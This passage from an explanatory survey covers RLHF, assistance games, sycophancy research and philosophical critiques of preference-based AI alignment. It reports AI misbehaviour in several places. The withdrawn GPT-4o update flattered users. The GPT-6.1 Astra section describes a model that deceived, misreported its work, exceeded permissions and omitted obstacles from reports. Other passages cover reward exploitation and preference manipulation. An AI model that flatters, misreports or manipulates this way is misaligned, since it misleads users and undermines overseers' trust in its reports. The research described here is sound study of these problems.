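An assistant can also harm people other than its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids in which an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued her own goals. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, compared with a reference assistant such as one that moves at random, in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. These figures include any reduction, however small, so they do not measure how much empowerment the bystander lost. The frequency varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids, and a more capable assistant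 did not always do more harm. An assistant that correctly infers its user's goal could do the same damage if the user doesn't care about the bystander.

### Language models that ask before acting

When a request is ambiguous, a language-model assistant can ask what the user meant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision whether to ask as an assistance game played in conversation. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer a possible question under each interpretation, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

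Suppose there are two interpretations, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience.

| Situation | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, mistakes are final | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 95% sure, mistakes are final | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 70% sure, the user can correct mistakes | 0.97 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, and when it is wrong it earns 0.9 after a correction. It should therefore act at once, but a method that asked questions until it was confident would ask first.

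On ADAPT, a set of household planning tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences without training. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a strategy of always asking. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning alone did not teach them when to ask. Language models played all the users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by using one model of the user to answer REVOIR's questions and a different one as REVOIR's internal model.

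In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that extracts goals from the conversation instead of using a fixed list. It keeps a ranked list of these goals, which it revises as the user changes her mind. They report that it aligned better with users' intentions than assistants that did not track goals explicitly.

Other researchers train the language model itself by reinforcement learning with simulated users. *UserRL* (2025) does this over several turns of conversation. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for choosing when to ask and what to ask, and another language model judges the questions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes close to the design Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. It extracts users' goals from real conversations and gives each goal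 to a simulated user and a judge, but hides it from the assistant. It also identifies a gap between simulated and real users as a problem for this kind of training.

The choice of simulated user matters because real users often leave things out. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents to serve people who describe their needs incompletely. After training, some agents acted without asking for confirmation, which the paper warns could harm these people in practice. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains assistants on incomplete requests, with a limited number of questions, but then tests them with users and measures both the quality of the result and the burden of answering.

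### From blueprints to open-ended work

These experiments show that an assistant can save people effort when a designer can specify the possible goals and check the result. Those conditions also make the theorems' assumptions easier to satisfy. Russell's basic result requires the machine to assign some probability to the person's true goal. In Minecraft, the network could represent every possible house, and the training and test houses came from the same collection. REVOIR, however, covers only the interpretations that a language model generates, so it may miss what the user means unless a later reply mentions it.

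Good performance also does not show that an assistant has found the best pair of policies that the theorems describe. AssistanceZero learns a good response to one fixed model of a builder, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that it performs well in practice but has not been proven to play optimally. Its guarantees for other people are therefore no better than that model.

The participants also had a blueprint, so they never had to decide what kind of house they wanted. Someone who asks an assistant to help plan a career may not know what she wants until she sees its suggestions, and no simulator can check the result against her true goal.

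## Observations of language models trained on human preferences

People who cannot say what kind of career they want can often say which of two plans they prefer. RLHF turns such judgements into a training signal. Companies have used it to train chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, so people have found its faults in ordinary conversations as well as in experiments.

### How RLHF works

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and asked which clip came closer to the desired behaviour. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach one robot to do a backflip. The researchers used the noisily rational rule with one change, assuming that a rater answers at random a tenth of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right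 answer is obvious.

OpenAI then applied the method to text, most influentially in InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests.
3. Raters compare several of its answers to the same request. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.
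4. A reward model learns to predict these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

Many developers now combine the last two steps. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(η · r(y)), and solving for the reward gives

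r(y) = (1/η) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published this method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in 2023.

### Where human judgements now enter

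Human comparisons are one of several sources of reward today. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like them.

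Anthropic replaced some human comparisons with AI feedback in 2022. In its method, constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers according to written principles. When the company published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what share of the reward comes directly from human comparisons.

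For mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without preferences, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on such checks to train its R1 model to reason. It also used a reward model for general helpfulness, which it trained on comparisons made by another language model. Human preferences may still have influenced those comparisons, since the model that made them had learned from people, but this influence is hard to trace.

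### What RLHF takes from the research programme

Like the research programme, RLHF derives its objective from human behaviour instead of a designer's formula, and it uses the noisily rational rule to relate that behaviour to the objective. Developers usually fix β at 1 for every rater and every comparison, which treats all errors as random noise of the same kind.

Training a language model on human preferences leaves out the machine's uncertainty about the objective while it acts. A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, and the language model learns to score well as if that number were correct. The penalty for moving away from the starting model adds some caution, but it applies equally whether an answer's reward is well established or a guess. Once training ends, the developers no longer need the reward model. A user's complaint changes the text the chatbot responds to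 but not the objective behind its training. The chatbot may still apologise and try something else, because raters liked answers that did so.

RLHF also does not model the person as a partner. Raters supply labels, usually for somebody else's conversation, and the method does not account for how they might teach the machine or react to its next question. The assistance-game theorems therefore do not apply to RLHF, even when the reward model fits the raters perfectly.

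### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

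The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that all these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

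Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the flattery, because it measured much the same reaction that the new signal rewarded.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it intended. The Model Spec already included a section against flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if user trials go well.

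### How much human raters reward flattery

Counting how often a chatbot agrees with users exaggerates what researchers call *sycophancy*, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They used a language model to grade answers and compared its grades with people's, which matched on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

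They first asked whether human raters prefer agreement of any kind, using three public datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

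The preference for agreement was small, and often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

AI feedback can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that would lead an AI judge to favour flattering answers. They then trained a small language model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the result shows that AI feedback can cause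 flattery, not that it usually does.

The largest effect came after training, when placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had similarly noticed that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Which stage of training produces flattery

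In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models after each stage of training. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user argued against it. The second measured how often it sided with a user's opinion. The third measured how often its personal advice spared the user's feelings, for example by accepting a questionable premise. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more flattery.

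| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
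| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery was already there after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose most in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

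These results do not rule out preference learning as a cause of flattery. Much of the SFT data came from language models that had already been through preference training, and those models may have passed on a habit that began with human raters. Language models also supplied most of the comparisons in these three recipes, so the study is a weak test of human preferences. In each of the three models, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to flattery, and preferred answers activated it more strongly than rejected ones. The preference data therefore pushed towards flattery on average, even where the models' behaviour barely changed.

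How often a model changes its answer in response to a user's claim depends on both how much the claim influences the model and how confident the model was beforehand. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these factors by measuring the model's lead for its own answer in log-odds, with and without the claim. For example, if the claim reduces the lead by 1.5, a model that started with a lead of 1 changes its answer while one that started at 3 keeps it, although the claim influenced both equally.

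A study of 13 models from five families used multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Even models with only pre-training gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user simply objected. Every model with further training gave way more often than its pre-trained version, including those that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the user named an alternative, most gave up confident answers about as readily as doubtful ones.

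This seems to contradict the first three rows of the table, where pre-trained models gave way most, but the methods differ. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's probabilities for each option, while Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful arguments and had another language model judge the written replies. Pre-trained models often write incoherent replies, which makes the second test harder to interpret.

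### Optimising past the point where the reward model is right

A reward model only approximates what raters prefer, and a language model optimised strongly enough against it will exploit its errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the smaller models. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

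One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a is 2 and b is 0.5. The gold score peaks at 2 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 brings d to 3, and the gold score falls to 1.5. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did no better than stopping earlier.

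The gold reward model was a neural network, so these experiments leave out the errors that people make. In one stage of training R1, DeepSeek's engineers used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit the reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation can turn a small bias into a large one. Consider a request that contains a false claim, and let p be the chance that the original model agrees with it. After optimisation, that chance changes by

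p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z,

where M₁ is the average of exp(η · r) over agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. A model that almost never agreed to begin with barely changes, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

Average rewards are sensitive to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose answers that correct the user always score 1, while nine in ten answers that agree score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, all of it from the rare charming ones, which is still below the average of 1 for correcting answers.

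| Strength of optimisation, η | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 95% |

The model becomes more honest under weak optimisation but almost always agrees under strong optimisation. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only an early version of the model, would miss the problem.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreeing answers more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts for moderate optimisation.

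They also derive the smallest correction that would stop optimisation from increasing agreement. It is a penalty of log(M₁/M₀)/η on agreeing answers, applied whenever that number is positive. In the example with η at 3, a penalty of about 1.23 brings the chance of agreeing back to 30 per cent. They did not test the correction. In practice a developer would need to detect false claims and subtle agreement reliably, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

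They conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who wrote a request also rates the answers, because she will favour answers that reflect her misconceptions. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the requests.

### Putting psychology into training

Two methods try to replace the usual assumption about raters with something closer to the psychology of choice. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published the first, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), in 2024. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison. Let ρ be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. KTO values a good answer at

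σ(k · (ρ − z)),

where σ is the logistic function, z is a reference point based on how far the whole model has moved, and k sets how quickly the value levels off. For a bad answer the sign inside the brackets is reversed.

With k at 1 and z at 0, raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases the value of a good answer by 0.23, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07. This imitates the reference point and diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory. Separate weights on good and bad answers can represent loss aversion, but they are equal by default, and KTO omits decision weights. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the training method but little evidence about raters, because nobody measured whether they judge answers relative to z.

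Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May, try to remove bias from the training signal. They give each comparison its own rationality,

β = σ(k · (θ − D)),

where D is a language model's estimate of the chance that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold and k is the steepness. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D at 0.1 has a β of 0.98, and one with D at 0.9 has a β of 0.02. A suspicious choice then has about one fiftieth of the initial influence on the reward model, so a single sound judgement can outweigh three biased ones.

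One experiment compared the usual fixed β with an adjusted β on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. The biased answer was marked as preferred in three comparisons out of four. A language model trained with the fixed β gave the correct answer 1.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.4 per cent before training. With the adjusted β, it was correct 67.6 per cent of the time. When only half the labels were biased, it was correct 47.9 per cent of the time with the fixed β and 82.7 per cent with the adjusted β.

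The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. The correct-answer rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types that it detected little better than chance. A second test, with 21 questions, was too small to show a significant improvement over the untrained model.

Horter and colleagues used no real raters. They created the biased labels from questions with known correct answers, which makes the task much easier than judging whether someone who prefers a gentle reply is biased or simply likes gentleness. A low β also doesn't describe a systematic error, because under the formula even a very noisy rater is never more likely to pick the worse answer than the better one. The method therefore protects the reward model by ignoring suspicious choices. Deciding which choices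 to ignore requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and here that assumption comes from a language model. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

KTO builds biases in human judgement into the language model's training objective, whereas Horter and colleagues treat departures from rational judgement as errors to discount.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of attribution

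In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between such persistence and staying within authorised limits. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later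 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Preference learning could lead a model to write misleading reports about its work. Lang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees only part of what an assistant did can reward it for hiding failures. But a program that rewards finished tasks without checking the report could have the same effect, and so could imitation of misleading reports in the supervised fine-tuning data. The published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't specify which rewards OpenAI used or how it weighted them. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare copies of the model that differed only in their preference training. OpenAI knew every change it had made to GPT-4o, but because it had released several together, it could say only that each may have contributed to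 the model's sycophancy.

### The case for RLHF

Proponents of RLHF point out that people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write a rule for one. A reward model trained on their judgements can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. RLHF also needs little extra computing. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, the model it was based on.

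Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to GPT-3's. People who had supplied none of the training comparisons had similar preferences. Such approval is weak evidence by itself, since users also approved of the GPT-4o update, but InstructGPT improved on a more objective measure too. When it had to work from a given text, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

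Preference training can reduce flattery. It made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most questions. Christiano has defended RLHF as a simple method that researchers needed to get working before tackling tasks whose results people cannot judge without help.

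## Philosophical arguments about preferences as the target

Even a reward model that predicts every rater's choices perfectly could be the wrong thing to optimise if a machine should pursue something other than what people prefer. Philosophical argument can show that a term in a theorem, such as "the person's reward function", describes nothing real in some cases, but not how common those cases are or how much harm a machine would do in them.

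### Four assumptions about preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to each of four assumptions they attribute to what they call the preferentist approach. They think most alignment work relies on at least two of them.

*People roughly maximise a utility function.* Psychologists have measured systematic errors in how people choose, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues further object that utility functions leave things out. A reward function that scores each step separately can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because that depends on what the person said earlier. A designer can fix this by including the relevant history in the state. Reasons are harder to include. Suppose one person picks a film because it is artistic and another picks it because her friends are going. They have the same preference but would want different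 recommendations next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which a person judges her options by separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides. Accepting this objection would mean using a richer model of people, but it wouldn't change the programme's aim.

The claim that rational agents maximise expected utility requires their preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences would accept bad trades. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that the agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option it likes less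 than one it has already given up.

Gaps in a machine's preferences could even make it safer. Suppose an assistant adds up its reward over all requests, and gets 10 for an easy request and 6 for a hard one. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for easy things. That incentive disappears if the assistant compares only ways of handling the same sequence of requests, and has no preference between sequences. Nobody yet knows how to build assistants like this at scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the goal might also prevent such incentives. Their objection gives designers more options without undermining the theorems on assistance games.

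*Serving one person means satisfying her preferences.* One objection to this thesis is that preferences change over time, vary with context and depend on other people. Another is that raters in RLHF seldom report what they want from life. They judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so we can learn little from a reward model trained on their judgements beyond which answers are good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit the scope of reward learning, but accept it for tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against price.

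*Serving many people means maximising their combined preferences.* The main support for this is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility, that they share the same beliefs, and that the machine also maximises expected utility and prefers whatever everybody prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

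If people's preferences are incomplete, there are no individual utility functions to add. The preferences people report may also be the wrong ones to add. Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, without thinking that it should generate them. The objection defeats Harsanyi's argument as a general case for adding up preferences, but does not affect theorems about a machine that serves one person.

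### When a person has no preference

An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function and that the machine is uncertain what it is. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this leaves out a deeper doubt about whether she has one at all. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the function the machine is trying to estimate does not exist.

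Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better. But she doesn't find them equally good either, because then an extra £500 a year in the secure country would make moving better, and it doesn't. No utility function u fits this pattern, because if u(stay) = u(move) and u(move with £500) > u(move), then u(move with £500) > u(stay).

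Now suppose researchers make her choose anyway, many times. She splits evenly between staying and moving, whether or not moving comes with the money. Between the two ways of moving, she takes the money 99 per cent of the time. If a machine fits the noisily rational rule to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it will predict that she chooses moving with the money over staying 68 per cent of the time. It will conclude that she should move and attribute the mismatch with her actual choices to her mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forced choices can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

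That paper proposes keeping the assistance game but giving the person several utility functions, so that each outcome has a list of values instead of a single number. On the usual rule, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on one. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, moving scores 3 and 8, and moving with the money scores 3 and 8.1. Moving with the money then beats moving without it, and neither beats staying, which matches her preferences exactly. A machine could also be uncertain about how many utility functions she has, and the original game is the case where she has one. Designers can therefore represent the doubt that Spizzirri describes, but they need a richer model.

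Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the machine still has to act. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and he thinks asking every time is impractical. The problem is more serious when there are many such decisions. People rarely face choices as large as emigrating, so an assistant could leave those to its user. Spizzirri's own example is a system that moderates online content and has to balance free expression against safety in far more cases than people could review. Somebody has to set the weights for such a system, and preference learning cannot find the correct ones if none exist.

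Leaving hard choices to the user also needs a new justification, because the argument from the off-switch game no longer works. Suppose an action is worth +1 under one of the user's utility functions and −1 under the other, and she would decide by tossing a coin. Waiting for her decision is worth +½ under the first and −½ under the second, so it is neither better nor worse than acting at once. The machine learns nothing from her decision about which option is better. A designer who wants the machine to wait must make deference a separate goal, as Nayebi does.

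It is also hard to tell when a person has no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour rarely distinguishes incommensurable options from equally good ones, or from options the person is unsure about. Giving raters an "incommensurable" button would help only if they could reliably tell these cases apart. The £500 test can rule out equality, but the money might also make no difference to someone who hasn't worked out which country she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences. These show that the problem is real, but not how often an assistant would face it.

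Spizzirri also objects that any fixed description of human values will go out of date as machines change the world it was written for. For example, a designer may require an assistant to obtain its user's consent, but years later the user may agree to things only because the assistant has built up her trust. He says Russell's approach reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the machine can revise its beliefs about the user's utility function but not the assumption that she has one. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools, and says it is unknown whether anyone can build the more open kind of system he favours.

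### When preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can alter. Russell is a co-author.

In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

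- If her earlier preferences count, the assistant must refuse, however good her reasons for changing her mind.
- If her later preferences count, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Another example shows why a machine might try to change someone's preferences. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one the machine shows him is worth −100. It turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100 to him. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each theory is valued by Bob's preferences when he sees it, showing him three is worth +100 in total, so the machine shows them. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimise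 this kind of total.

Most people would call this manipulation, but the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the formal model alone which outcome is right. They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

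| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The machine gets her to approve of whatever it did |
| The person at the start | The machine holds her to preferences she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help her develop further, and may still influence her badly |
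| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves her development unchanged | The machine may do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | The machine offers clickbait, and is less capable |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, none of them worse off than without the machine | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

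Relying on a person's initial preferences can even defeat those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that optimises for this ambition urges him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he does so and hates it.

The last row of the table is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It never harms any version of the person, by that version's own standards, but it may prevent the machine from helping at all. They conclude that designers must either accept this caution or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Better inference would not remove the need for this decision, because the analysis already assumes that the machine knows every reward function and how each one changes. The examples are tiny and show only that each rule can fail. Carroll and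 colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

The objection that preferences change limits the programme most. The standard theorems define benefit by a fixed goal, which is reasonable for a kitchen robot making lunch. But when an assistant spends years with someone, her preferences change, and "beneficial" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which of them count.

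Russell worried about such influence before he co-wrote this paper. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he lists the resurgence of fascism among the effects of click-maximising algorithms, which is a much stronger claim than the one about polarisation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

### Malice, envy and other people's needs

A machine that satisfied everyone's preferences would also help people who enjoy hurting others. Russell first replies that a machine can learn what a sadist wants without becoming sadistic. To decide how much the sadist's wishes should count, he writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's well-being. If the factor is negative, she gains from his suffering. Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out of the total, and Russell thinks designers can reasonably do the same, with caution.

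He is less sure about envy and pride, which are far more common and have a similar mathematical effect. Suppose Alice gives Bob's well-being a weight of 0.5 because she cares about him, but also loses 0.25 for every unit by which he is better off than she is, and gains as much when he is worse off. Her utility is then

own + 0.5 × Bob's − 0.25 × (Bob's − own) = 1.25 × own + 0.25 × Bob's.

She makes the same trade-offs as someone who gives Bob a weight of only 0.2 and feels no envy. A machine designed to ignore envy should use a weight of 0.5 for her and 0.2 for the other person, but their choices between Bob's well-being and their own would not reveal which person was which. Russell notes this difficulty and adds that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem. He leaves open whether machines should ignore them.

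Adding up utilities also has odd results when everyone is decent. If Bob gives Alice's well-being a weight of 0.5 and she cares only about herself, the total counts her well-being 1.5 times and his once. Bob's concern for Alice therefore makes the machine tend to favour her. Russell answers that Bob would not mind, and asks sceptics to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. He admits that if Bob did resent the inequality, the model would have to be different.

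Russell is more optimistic than many economists about comparing one person's utility with another's. He expects people's scales to differ, but usually not by very large factors, and thinks machines could start with broad assumptions and learn more from observation. But he has no solution for decisions that affect how many people will exist. Parfit showed that plausible steps lead from a small, very happy population to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. Russell suspects the theory is missing some basic axioms, and warns that machines may need an answer before philosophers have one.

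Russell also describes a household robot that greets its hungry owner, Harriet, and then leaves for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot. He suggests that it should have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might compensate her when it needs the robot elsewhere. He offers these ideas for further work and does not derive them from his three principles.

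### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the Somalia problem more directly. They propose that a machine should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should serve its user and refuse to harm others, so it would make Harriet's dinner. It should also leave hard choices to her and let her values change without manipulating them.

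Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose combining the standards of everyone concerned by seeking agreement instead of adding them up. Copyright holders might have a veto over a chatbot that copies their stories, no matter how many users want one. When raters judge whether an answer is harmful, the people most exposed to the harm might count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach is also more realistic politically, since no company or government has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially.

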